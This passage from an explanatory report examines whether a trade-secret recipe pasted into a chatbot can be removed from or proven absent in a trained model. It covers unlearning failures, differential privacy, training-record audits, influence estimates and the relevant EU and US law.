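Later work has mostly refined these tests. *OpenUnlearning* (2025) found the research fragmented and compared eight methods on ten measures within one framework. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) proposed a new method but still tested it on WMDP and MUSE.

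### How the knowledge comes back

A model that scores well on an unlearning benchmark may still hold the information and only have stopped giving the answer. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two unlearning methods, representation misdirection and an older one. Simple changes, such as rewording the question or putting five examples before it, could raise a model's accuracy on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored nearly all of the model's original performance.

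An unlearned model that gives the right answers again after further training might simply have learned them from that training. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that rules this out. They took facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years in which unconnected events happened, and divided them into five groups of 157. After making the model unlearn all five groups, they retrained it on four and tested it on the fifth. If unlearning had erased the fifth group, training on the other four could not have restored it. But the model recovered at least 88% of its original accuracy with every unlearning method they tried, which shows that the facts were still in the weights.

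This applied to facts learned in pretraining. Unlearning seemed to hold up better when Deeb and Roger tested it on invented birthdays, which they had recently taught the models by fine-tuning. That is mildly encouraging for Marta, whose chat would probably have entered the model late in training. It also means that tests like TOFU, which use fine-tuned facts, may overstate how reliably unlearning works on material learned earlier.

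Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Companies often store each weight with fewer digits, a step called quantization, so that the model can run on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost before they were compressed, and 83% after compression to four bits per weight.

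Rounding explains the difference. Four-bit quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step size, which is the largest weight in the group divided by eight. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step size is 0.1. A weight that unlearning changed from 0.312 to 0.318 still rounds to 0.3, so after compression it is the same as it would have been without unlearning. Developers deliberately keep the changes this small because larger ones damage the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues made larger changes in only the most relevant parts of the network, which helped, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

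A user can also recover unlearned text by asking repeatedly. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that most evaluations of unlearning miss this because they always pick the model's most likely next token. Once the model picks the first token of a secret, the rest may become much more likely. If unlearning lowers the chance of producing Marta's recipe from one in five to one in a thousand, a single test will almost certainly find nothing, but a competitor who asks a thousand times may well get it.

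A competitor could exploit two of these failures, rewording and repeated questions, in any chatbot. To exploit further training, they would need the weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the model. Providers of closed models sell such services, and Liu and Mireshghallah extracted memorized books from GPT-4o by fine-tuning it. The provider might also bring the recipe back by accident, because it regularly trains and compresses its own models. Reinforcement learning on harmless facts has already made old email addresses easier to extract from DeepSeek-V3.1.

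### Unlearning followed by distillation

The most promising recent method is to unlearn first and then move what remains into a new set of weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues first showed why adjusting a model's answers isn't enough. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically, even on Korean text, so the bilingual model appeared to have unlearned Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the originally bilingual one learned it much faster.

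A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, never had any Korean in its weights. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. This fits research on subliminal learning, in which hidden traits passed easily between models only when they had the same starting weights.

Training from random weights costs a great deal, so the researchers developed a compromise called UNDO. They first make the model unlearn by an ordinary method. Next, they damage a copy by shrinking all its weights and adding noise:

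new weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise.

Here α, between 0 and 1, controls the amount of damage, and β scales the noise. Finally, the damaged copy trains on the outputs of the undamaged one until it regains about 95% of its performance on everything else. A larger α removes more of the hidden knowledge but lengthens the repair.

At its strongest, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% as much computing. For a model that takes three months to pretrain, that would be roughly eight to ten weeks, which no provider will spend on removing one chat. UNDO makes more sense when a provider is already distilling a large model into a cheaper one, because unlearning beforehand adds little computing.

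Lee, Foote and colleagues report weaker results in a more realistic test. They applied a mild version of UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight Google model, to remove the dangerous knowledge covered by WMDP. The model became harder to retrain on that knowledge, but its score on general questions fell by about 4.9%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker results to too little repair, since they could train on only 0.015% as much text as Google had used. That is plausible. The test also targeted whole subjects, so it doesn't show that UNDO could remove one customer's recipe from a model and leave the rest of its chemistry knowledge intact.

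Not much had changed overall by mid-2026. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that recent findings have called into question gradient ascent's central place in the field. It adds that people who have the weights can still recover knowledge from models treated with the leading unlearning methods.

### Deciding what to remove

Even with a perfect removal method, someone has to specify what to remove. A developer can search a training set for a document and delete it, but Bogen and colleagues stress that this works only for separate pieces of data, before training begins. It can't target a pattern the model has learned from many texts.

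One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, so in that respect it is like a model retrained after all such pictures were removed. It can still draw him because people had shared their own photographs of him from places like Disney World. To prevent this, the developer would have to remove those photographs too, and perhaps pictures of other cartoon mice.

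Marta's request raises the same problem. If OpenAI removes only her original message, any synthetic exercises based on it stay in the training data. Removing everything about adding powders in stages would also remove a lot of public chemistry that other people rely on.

A user can also supply missing information in a prompt. If the model no longer connects zinc oxide with 62 °C but can still answer questions about resins, a competitor who already knows part of the process could describe that part, and the model might infer the rest.

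This makes retraining a poor way to settle who deserves credit for an answer. If a model retrained without Marta's chat still recommends 62 °C, OpenAI could argue that her chat made no difference. Bogen and colleagues think this kind of argument is wrong in copyright cases, because other copies or adaptations of the work may remain in the data.

### Why the weights cannot prove removal

Suppose OpenAI tells Marta that it has removed her recipe and shows an examiner the model's weights to prove it. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that the examiner could not confirm the claim, because the same weights can result from different training data.

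At each training step, the program takes a batch of texts, computes a change to the weights for each text, and applies the average change. Marta's chat might be one text among a thousand in its batch, so another batch without it could easily produce almost the same average. If such a batch exists for every step that used her chat, the provider could have reached the same final weights without it. Under a definition of unlearning based only on the weights, the provider has then unlearned her chat without doing anything.

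A training log doesn't necessarily prove that a model was trained without a particular conversation. The provider could record the weights and the batch at every step, and an examiner could repeat the steps to check that the results match. They never match perfectly, because computers round slightly differently, so the examiner has to allow a small error. A dishonest provider can therefore replace each batch in the log that contained Marta's chat with a similar one, leave the weights unchanged, and claim the chat was never used. Thudi and colleagues call this forging.

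The mathematics favours large batches. Let *b* be the number of texts in a batch, and let σ² measure how much the changes called for by individual texts vary. The chance that a batch's average differs from the overall average by at least ε is no more than

σ²/(*b*ε²).

Making the batches ten times larger reduces this limit to a tenth. When batches are large enough, nearly all of them move the weights in the same way, so a substitute is easy to find. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew many random batches that left out the chosen image and kept the one whose step came closest to the original. With 1,000 images per batch, the resulting weights differed from the originals by about a millionth.

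*The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that forging is much harder than this suggests. It proves, under certain assumptions, that the set of data points that can stand in for a given one shrinks extremely fast as the permitted error gets smaller. So a point drawn at random will almost never work unless someone has engineered the data. The paper also cites earlier work that found that forging is difficult and leaves detectable signs.

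The two results are compatible. Thudi and colleagues show that a substitute can exist if the examiner tolerates some error, and the reply shows that a strict examiner would rarely be fooled. The reply's result makes careful checks of the training log more useful, but it does little for someone who has only the finished weights. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) likewise says that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited, and it proposes testing the model's outputs instead.

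Thudi and colleagues conclude that a provider can prove only that it followed a certain procedure, and only if an outsider can check that procedure. *zkUnlearner* (2025) attempts such a check. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it, to show that retraining left out the chosen texts. It also includes defences against two known kinds of forging.

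### What the law demands

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with some exceptions. The right covers information about identifiable people, so it can apply to a chat linked to Marta's account, but it doesn't protect a company's secrets as such. If OpenAI kept the recipe but removed everything that could identify Marta, she might have no claim under the GDPR, and Halden Coatings would have to rely on its contract or on trade secret law.

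Regulators have disagreed about whether people's data rights extend to a model's weights. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, so people could assert their rights over an AI system's inputs and outputs but not over the model itself. That December, however, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in its Opinion 28/2024 that regulators must decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. Under the opinion, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting someone's data from it, or of obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

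That is a demanding test for a large language model, since researchers have recovered many email addresses from open models. The opinion also says that if a company trained a model unlawfully, regulators may order it to erase the data concerned. Where that isn't possible, they may order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, if this is proportionate. The opinion does not say which unlearning method would be good enough.

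The law may sometimes accept suppressing information instead of removing it. Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in member states, though not necessarily to delete the information behind them. By analogy, a regulator might accept a filter that stops a chatbot from giving out someone's address. A filter would protect Marta less, since it could miss a paraphrase.

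California gives businesses 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90. Since January 2025, its privacy law has also specified that personal information can exist in AI systems that can output it. A provider can delete a log within 90 days, but it could hardly retrain a large model for each request in that time. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR that would make it easier to justify training AI on personal data. People would then depend more on objecting before training starts.

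American regulators have gone furthest in ordering companies to destroy models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Everalbum, whose app stored people's photographs. The company had promised to delete the photographs of users who deactivated their accounts, but kept them, and it had used some users' photographs to develop face recognition. The settlement required it to delete the photographs of the deactivated accounts and any models or algorithms it had developed with users' photographs. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over a diet app that collected children's data. In 2023 it did so again with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops.

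These orders avoid the technical difficulties of unlearning, because a company that destroys the whole model doesn't have to find one person's data inside it. But the orders concerned specialised systems that a company could lose without closing its main business. An order to destroy a leading language model would affect hundreds of millions of users, and a court might well consider that disproportionate to the misuse of one chat.

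In January 2024, the FTC's staff warned AI companies that the agency could act against those that broke promises about customers' data, including promises not to train on it. The staff also noted that the FTC had made companies delete models before. This could help a user who had opted out if her provider broke its terms by training on her chats. Marta left the training setting on, so she would have no broken promise to complain about.

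## What a provider can guarantee, and how it could prove it

Removing a recipe from a trained model is very hard, so Halden Coatings would have done better to get a guarantee before Marta Lind typed the recipe in. Providers can offer five main kinds of guarantee, listed in the table. The first four keep a customer's text out of training, each more firmly than the one before. The fifth lets the provider train on the text but limits what the model can learn from any one record.

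| Guarantee | What it rules out, if the provider keeps it | What it leaves open | What the customer takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Training that the provider has promised not to do | Exceptions and later changes | That the provider follows its policy |
| Contract | The same, with a legal claim for a breach | Anything the contract doesn't mention, such as usage statistics | That a breach would come to light |
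| Not storing the text | Later training on it and leaks from logs | Use before deletion, and scores or statistics derived from it | That no copy survives |
| Processing the text where the provider cannot read it | Reading, logging and training | Faults in the chips or the software | The chip maker and whoever examined the software |
| Training with a mathematical limit | A large effect from any one record | Whatever many records have in common | That the provider added the noise and counted the records correctly |

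### Policies and contracts

A published policy is the easiest guarantee to give and to change. In January 2024, the US FTC warned AI companies against breaking their promises, wherever they made them, including in advertising. The warning covers promises not to train on customers' data, "be it directly or through workarounds". It doesn't define a workaround, but turning chats into synthetic exercises and training on those seems to be one.

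The FTC also warned that providers may break competition law as well as consumer law if they appropriate a customer's competitively significant information. For example, a provider may be able to infer from API traffic how large a business customer is and how fast it is growing. In February 2024 the agency added that a company can't quietly rewrite its terms to allow AI training on data it collected under earlier promises, according to Loeb & Loeb's *FTC Guidelines on Using Consumer Data for New AI Projects* (2024). Both warnings interpret existing law and create no new rules. The agency also has to learn of a breach before it can act, and a user whose chat wrongly entered training would normally see no sign of it.

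A contract gives the customer its own legal claim. It can also include terms that policies rarely offer, such as an auditor's right to inspect records. But the customer still has to discover the breach. A clause against training also doesn't cover usage statistics or what a human reviewer remembers, so the contract would need separate terms for those.

### Trade secrets typed into a chatbot

If someone types a secret into a chatbot without a contract, its owner may lose legal protection against everyone, including competitors. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), US law protects information that has commercial value because it is secret, but only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is not generally known or readily ascertainable.

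IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) describes two early rulings. In *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, a woman representing herself claimed that OpenAI had misappropriated frameworks she had developed with ChatGPT. The court dismissed her trade secret claim because she had shared the frameworks voluntarily and had not alleged that she took any measures to keep them secret. In the criminal case *United States v. Heppner*, the defendant wanted to withhold from prosecutors about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude. The judge refused to treat them as confidential communications with a lawyer, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on chats and disclose them to third parties.

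IPWatchdog concludes that giving a secret to a public AI tool without safeguards is legally the same as disclosing it to the world. That goes further than the rulings, since one plaintiff had alleged no precautions and the other case wasn't about trade secrets. Collings (2026), in *AI Practices To Protect Trade Secrets Amid Unstable Case Law*, says only that using a tool this way may undermine trade secret protection.

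Halden's position is weak because Marta used a personal account. A business contract that forbids the provider from training on or disclosing what users type resembles a non-disclosure agreement, which courts have long accepted as a reasonable measure. No court has decided whether such a contract is enough for an AI tool. IPWatchdog expects judges to also consider who had access and whether the company trained its staff, so a written ban on personal accounts would help Halden.

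Halden could also lose protection without any leak. If a chatbot can work out the recipe from public chemistry, a court might decide that the recipe is readily ascertainable. IPWatchdog found no reported decision on this point. Halden's claim could weaken as models get better at chemistry, even if no provider ever trained on the recipe.

### Zero retention and confidential computing

Zero retention is stronger than a promise about how a provider will use stored text, because the provider can't later train on text it has deleted. But Anthropic's zero retention still allows screening for abuse, and IPWatchdog warns that an opponent in court could use whatever the screening keeps to argue that a company's precautions were inadequate. A provider could in principle train on text before deleting it, and Cursor's five-hour updates show how short that interval could be. Customers can't observe a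 deletion, and intermediaries such as OpenRouter can't fully check it either.

Confidential computing replaces some of this trust with hardware. The processor encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's owner can't read it. Before the customer sends anything, the chip produces an attestation, a signed statement that includes a fingerprint of the loaded software. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a version outsiders have examined. If both checks pass, the device encrypts the prompt so that only that program can read it. Apple uses similar principles in Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that are too large for a phone, and publishes the software for inspection.

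An attestation identifies the program, but someone still has to check that the program doesn't save or forward prompts. The customer also has to trust the chip maker. The hardware is most vulnerable to someone who can physically handle it, and researchers have extracted signing keys from server chips by attaching inexpensive equipment to the memory. A provider that runs its own data centre has this physical access, so the guarantee would be more convincing if a different company ran the machines.

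Confidential computing also makes safety monitoring harder. Anthropic's reviewers, for example, could not investigate attacks spread over many requests if nobody at the company could read the text. A customer that wants to avoid the provider altogether can run an open-weight model on its own computers, if it can afford to and is willing to give up the best closed models.

### How differential privacy works

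Differential privacy compares two training sets, *D* and *D*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Let *M* be the training method and *S* any set of possible results. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard definition. The method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

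A smaller ε means a stricter limit, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

To achieve this, developers change each training step. Normally, the program computes a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change, for every text in the batch and averages the gradients. In private training, it first clips any gradient *g* that is longer than a fixed limit *C* by multiplying it by *C*/|*g*|, so a gradient five times longer than the limit is cut to a fifth of its length. This limits how much one text can contribute. The program then adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the batch size. The noise makes any one text's contribution hard to distinguish from chance. Developers calculate ε from the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance that a given text is in a batch.

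If we ignore δ, ε limits how much anyone can learn about whether a record was in the training data. With ε = 2, the odds that it was can rise by a factor of at most e^2, or about 7.4. Someone who started at even odds could become at most 88% sure, and someone who started at 1% could reach at most about 7%.

The same factor limits what a competitor can extract. Suppose a rival's question would bring out Marta's figures 5% of the time if her chat had not been in the training data. With ε = 2, including her chat could multiply that chance by at most 7.4, to 37%. This limit is weak for a temperature that is already likely from the chemistry, but very strong for a random API key, because 7.4 times the tiny chance of producing the key without her chat is still practically zero.

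If the same secret appears in five records, the limit weakens to ε = 10 and the factor becomes about 22,000, so even odds could rise to 99.995%. The guarantee then barely protects Marta's temperature, though it would still protect the API key, apart from the allowance for δ.

Once training ends, no one can weaken the guarantee using the model alone. The same limit applies even if a competitor questions the model, fine-tunes it on other data or distills it. The limit could be exceeded only if the provider used the conversation again. This is a large advantage over unlearning and output filters, which people have defeated in all three ways.

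### What VaultGemma gained and lost

In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe training a billion-parameter Google model with differential privacy from the start, using ε of at most 2 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. To test for memorization, they gave the model the first 50 tokens of about a million training passages and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact or approximate matches, whereas every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorized some text.

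Google Research's *VaultGemma* reports that private training needs much larger batches and more computation, and is less stable. In each training step, VaultGemma's program added noise with a typical size of 0.61*C* to every weight. Over a billion weights, the noise has a total length of about 19,400*C*. With a batch of 1,000 sequences, the combined gradients could have a length of at most 1,000*C*, so the noise would be much larger than the gradients. VaultGemma instead used batches of about 518,000 sequences.

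The model also lost a lot of capability. The table compares it with Google's similar-sized Gemma 3 and with the larger version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

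Sinha and colleagues estimated that private training was roughly five years behind ordinary training. A year later, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) still chose VaultGemma to study private pretraining in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They found that VaultGemma was less accurate on facts than ordinary Gemma models.

Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on Wikipedia articles about AI written after its training data ended. They then had it write about the same topics and used an automatic checker to compare its claims with the articles. The share of correct claims was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. Private fine-tuning gave 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with the stricter ε = 8, so the stricter model had learned nothing measurable. A privately trained model learned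 a fact only if it appeared several times, and it often made up false facts in place of those it hadn't learned.

For a provider, this defeats much of the purpose of training on specialists' chats, since the rare details are what make them valuable. Letting training change a smaller part of the model reduces the loss in quality. *DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that this works better than privately training all the weights, but that private fine-tuning in general still often falls clearly short of ordinary fine-tuning. Training on preferences may suffer more. *Vision Paper* (2026) notes that it relies on the difference between two gradients, a weaker signal that noise can more easily drown out. The paper's estimate of how many more examples would be needed is conjecture, but the problem matters here because preference training is one of the likelier uses of chat data.

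### One record, one user or one company

A guarantee of ε = 2 means little until the provider specifies what counts as a record. For VaultGemma, a record was a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A 3,000-token chat fills about three of these, so for the whole chat ε would be 6 and the factor e^ε about 400. Google's sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted as a separate record. For seven copies of one sequence, ε would be 14 and the factor about 1.2 million.

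A user with 200 such chats would have about 600 sequences, which brings ε to 1,200 and guarantees nothing. To protect a user, the provider has to clip the combined contribution of all her chats. To protect Halden, it would have to clip the combined contribution of all the company's employees and add enough noise to hide the whole company. The model would then learn less from each customer. Even this wouldn't cover a copy of the recipe that a supplier had pasted into its own account.

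Synthetic data causes the same difficulty. If a provider turns Marta's chat into fifty exercises and treats each as a separate record, a limit of ε = 2 per exercise becomes ε = 100 for her recipe. To keep the limit at 2 for the recipe, the provider would have to count all fifty exercises as hers.

Differential privacy is designed to let a model learn what many people's data have in common. If chats from 400 chemists make a model better at coatings, the method is working as intended. Differential privacy would therefore not help a start-up that fears its AI provider will learn the whole field from the provider's customers.

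### Records that an auditor can search

Customers can't tell from a model's answers whether a provider honoured its contract or added the noise. To prove either, the provider needs a detailed training record that it can't alter once a dispute begins.

Cryptographic hashes make this possible. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint that changes completely if one letter changes, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. A Merkle tree combines the documents' fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, remains. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains how a developer can publish the root to commit itself to a dataset without revealing the contents. To prove later that Marta's chat was among a billion documents, the provider would reveal only the chat's fingerprint and about 30 others.

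If the documents are sorted by fingerprint, the provider can also prove that an exact copy of Marta's chat is missing by revealing the two neighbouring fingerprints that hers would fall between. But if a privacy filter has replaced her name, the filtered chat has a different fingerprint and could be present despite the proof. An auditor therefore has to search the text itself for shared runs of words, to catch light edits, and for similar meaning, to catch paraphrases.

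Such a search would expose other users' conversations to the auditor. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, a system that could avoid this. The provider commits to its data and weights, proves that it produced the weights by training on that data, and later answers an auditor's queries with proofs that don't reveal the data. In principle, one of those queries could be a search for Marta's recipe.

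Even a search by meaning can't distinguish an exercise based on Marta's chat from a textbook passage on the same problem, so the record has to show where each item came from. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes storing each item's source and licence, along with a fingerprint of its preprocessing. A complete record would also list the conversations behind each synthetic text and the ratings behind each reward model. It would also have to cover earlier models, because a model trained on Marta's chat might generate training text for the next one.

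One matching document is enough to prove that the provider used a chat, but proving that it did not requires a record of every dataset, at every stage, for every model that contributed. Any dataset missing from that record could have contained the chat. *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI* (2023) observed that developers tended to make general, unverifiable claims about their data, especially for fine-tuning, reward models and reinforcement learning, where a provider is most likely to use conversations.

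### Checking the record against the model

A record can look complete and still be false. To check it, an auditor could repeat every training step and compare the results, but *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) notes that this amounts to training the model again.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces checks that need less computation, called proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor its data, code and saved versions of the weights. Models predict a text unusually well just after training on it, so the auditor tests whether each saved version does best on the data the developer lists as used just before saving it. Testing 1% of the data adds about 1.3% to the computation needed for training. The auditor repeats training only for suspicious segments.

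The developer must also derive the model's starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the whole dataset. Changing one document then changes both, which makes it much harder to forge a log with substitute data.

These checks can't settle Marta's case. Choi and colleagues warn that the checks miss small additions. In one test, the researchers secretly added 5% more data to a segment of training, then detected the addition by rerunning the segment. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so a 3,000-token chat would have added 0.0006%. They also warn that the protocol doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. In addition, the auditor must be able to see the developer's secrets.

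*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that records every training step in a signed chain. Each entry holds fingerprints of the data and of the weights before and after the step, and the system repeats a random sample of steps to check them. An auditor can ask whether the training included or excluded a particular text. With the system, training a model with two billion parameters took at most 19% longer.

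The system reliably caught secret data in amounts large enough to corrupt a model, even when it repeated only 1% of the steps. A single chat is harder to catch. If repeating a step is the only way to expose a false entry, an auditor who repeats 1% of the steps has a 1% chance of finding one false step and about a 95% chance of finding at least one of 300. The method also assumes that the developer can't tamper with the software that signs the record. Liu and Sharma state that the method can't certify anything about a model that outsiders can use only through an API, so a closed provider would have to give an auditor more access.

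Zero-knowledge proofs could keep the data and weights secret, but proving every training step is very slow. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes per step for a small image classifier. At that speed, proving the 100,000 steps that VaultGemma took would need almost three years, and each step of a language model would take far longer. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes proofs that a developer clipped and added noise at each step of private training. According to *zkLLMPoT*, these can take about 100 hours even for a standard set of small photographs.

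Liang and colleagues give a narrower proof, which shows how well a provider's model predicts a given text. The provider commits to its finished weights before the auditor chooses the text. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. Marta could use this to get the scores she needs to test her canaries, the random bird names she planted in her chats, though she would also need proof that the committed weights belong to the model customers use. A good score on the recipe itself would only suggest that the provider had trained on it.

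Some researchers have tried to test directly whether documents are absent from a model's training data. *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with a public one that can't have trained on the documents. Two models that haven't seen a set of documents tend to rank them similarly by difficulty, and training on the documents changes a model's ranking. In one comparison, the correlation between two models' rankings of Wikipedia articles fell from 0.84 to 0.25 after one of them trained on the articles.

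In the test, Shetty and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the public model on the documents while making it imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking agrees more closely with the original's than with the copy's, they take this as evidence that the suspect model didn't train on the documents. Halden could run the test with about 100 chats if the provider supplied token probabilities, using any public model released before those chats as the reference. However, the result applies only to the whole set, so a provider that had trained on just one of the 100 chats would probably pass.

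Attested hardware is a more practical way to get a complete record, because training would run much faster than with a zero-knowledge proof at every step. A chip could sign a statement that identifies the program it ran and gives fingerprints of the weights it started with, the dataset it read, and the weights it produced. If a chain of these statements ran from the random initial weights to the released model, no dataset could be used without being listed. The auditor would have to trust the chips and would still need to search the datasets for derived copies.

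### Estimating influence without retraining

Even a perfect record of the data doesn't show what a conversation did to the model. Influence functions estimate this from the finished weights. If *L* is the prediction error, the influence of a training text *z* on the model's error for another text *z*′ is roughly

∇*L*(*z*′)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*),

where ∇*L* is the gradient and *H* describes how the average error curves as the weights change. The score is high if the adjustment that helps the model predict Marta's chat would also help it predict the answer the rival received.

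The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which is rarely true of large models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) therefore interprets the score as the model's response to giving a text slightly more weight, not as a direct prediction of what would happen if the model were retrained without that text. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the actual effect of removing data.

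Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions in *Under the Influence* by training small models with and without the sentences that supported particular facts. They then checked whether the influence estimates identified those sentences for facts that a model had learned only when the sentences were present. At most 26% of the ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned both halves of the fact, such as Paris and France. With one method, 66% mentioned only one half. In a dispute, such a list could give an investigator places to look, but it could also wrongly identify a chat as the source.

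*How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) proposes a way to predict, to any desired accuracy, what a model would have done if chosen data had been left out of its training. During training, the developer computes how the final weights would respond to random combinations of small changes in the data. The developer can later use these results to estimate the effect of leaving out a particular chat.

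The computation needed for training grows with the inverse square of the permitted error. Ignoring smaller factors, an error of 0.1 requires roughly 100 times as much computation, and an error of 0.01 roughly 10,000 times as much. The proof also assumes that a model's behaviour changes smoothly enough as data is removed, which Gunn has checked only on a tiny model. The theoretical result is promising, but no provider could use it on a leading model today.

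### Training with and without the conversation

The most direct test is to train matched models with and without Marta's chat and compare their answers. The models should share the same starting weights and, as far as possible, the same data order.

The number of models needed depends on the size of the effect. Let *d* be the difference the chat makes and *s* the typical variation between runs. With *n* models on each side, the difference between the two averages varies by about *s*√(2/*n*). For *d* to be twice that,

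*n* = 8(*s*/*d*)².

Suppose the recipe appears in 30% of answers from models trained with the chat and 5% from models trained without it, and results vary by five percentage points between training runs. Comparing one model of each kind would be enough in principle, though the provider needs several pairs to measure that variation. Small effects require far more models. If 400 chemists' chats together improve the model by ten points, Marta's share is 0.025 points. If results vary by half a point between runs, the provider would have to train 3,200 models with her chats and 3,200 without them to detect that share.

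Nobody will do that with a leading model. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* repeats a report that GPT-5 cost more than $2 billion to develop. Even if a full training run cost only a tenth of that, four runs, two for each side, would cost $800 million. Retraining tests are laborious even on a small scale. *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs to measure the effects of 50 texts on the smallest version of GPT-2.

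A provider has three cheaper options. The first applies if it used the chat only in a late round of fine-tuning: it can repeat that round and any later ones without the chat. This fully removes the chat's influence from that round, provided that no data derived from the chat entered training elsewhere.

A provider can also train small models on the same data. If a small model learns the recipe from one appearance, a large one probably can too. If the small model doesn't learn it, a large one still might, because larger models memorize more readily.

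The third option needs no retraining if the provider plans ahead. Before each training round, the provider sets aside a random 1% of conversations. Afterward, it compares how well the model predicts those conversations with how well it predicts the ones used in training. Because the choice is random, the two groups should otherwise be alike, so any difference beyond chance comes from training. This would show how much models typically retain from conversations. The provider could publish the result without exposing anyone's chats, though people could learn little from it about Marta's in particular.

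Comparisons between matched models can also be hard to interpret. Sindlinger and colleagues tested a model on 3,221 facts whose two halves appeared together at least ten times in Wikipedia, and it answered 20.5% correctly. They then removed the sentences supporting those correct answers and trained a second model, which still answered 17.3% of the 3,221 correctly. The second model had lost some correct answers and gained others. With fewer mentions of Warsaw, for example, a model may be more likely to name Prague as the Czech capital. A small overall change can therefore hide large effects on particular answers, so the provider and the customer should agree on the questions before the test.

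### Which evidence would settle what

The table ranks the evidence by how much it could settle about one conversation in a closed model.

| Evidence | What it could settle | Sense of "learned" |
|---|---|---|
| Complete record, checked against the model and searched for derived copies | Whether the provider used the chat at all | Membership |
| Matched models, or a repeat of the only round that used the chat | Whether the chat changed the answers | Influence, exact or restated content; use of a method only if the effect is large |
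| Matched models with and without a large group's chats | Whether the group improved the model | Collective effect |
| Comparison with conversations left out at random | How much the model typically retains | Average influence |
| Proven score on a text the auditor chooses | How readily the model reproduces that text | Exact wording; a hint of membership |
| Influence estimates | Which training texts to examine first | None by themselves |
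| A provider's unsupported statement | Only what the provider is willing to be held to | Depends on the wording |

The record comes first because it is the only evidence here that could settle the question on its own. If a complete record shows that neither the chat nor anything derived from it entered training, the model can't have learned from it. If the chat did enter, the provider can use the record to find which stage used it and decide which training to repeat. Without the record, even an honest provider might overlook a copy of the recipe, leave it in both sides of the comparison, and wrongly conclude that Marta's chat made no difference.

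## The 2026 dispute between mathematicians and OpenAI

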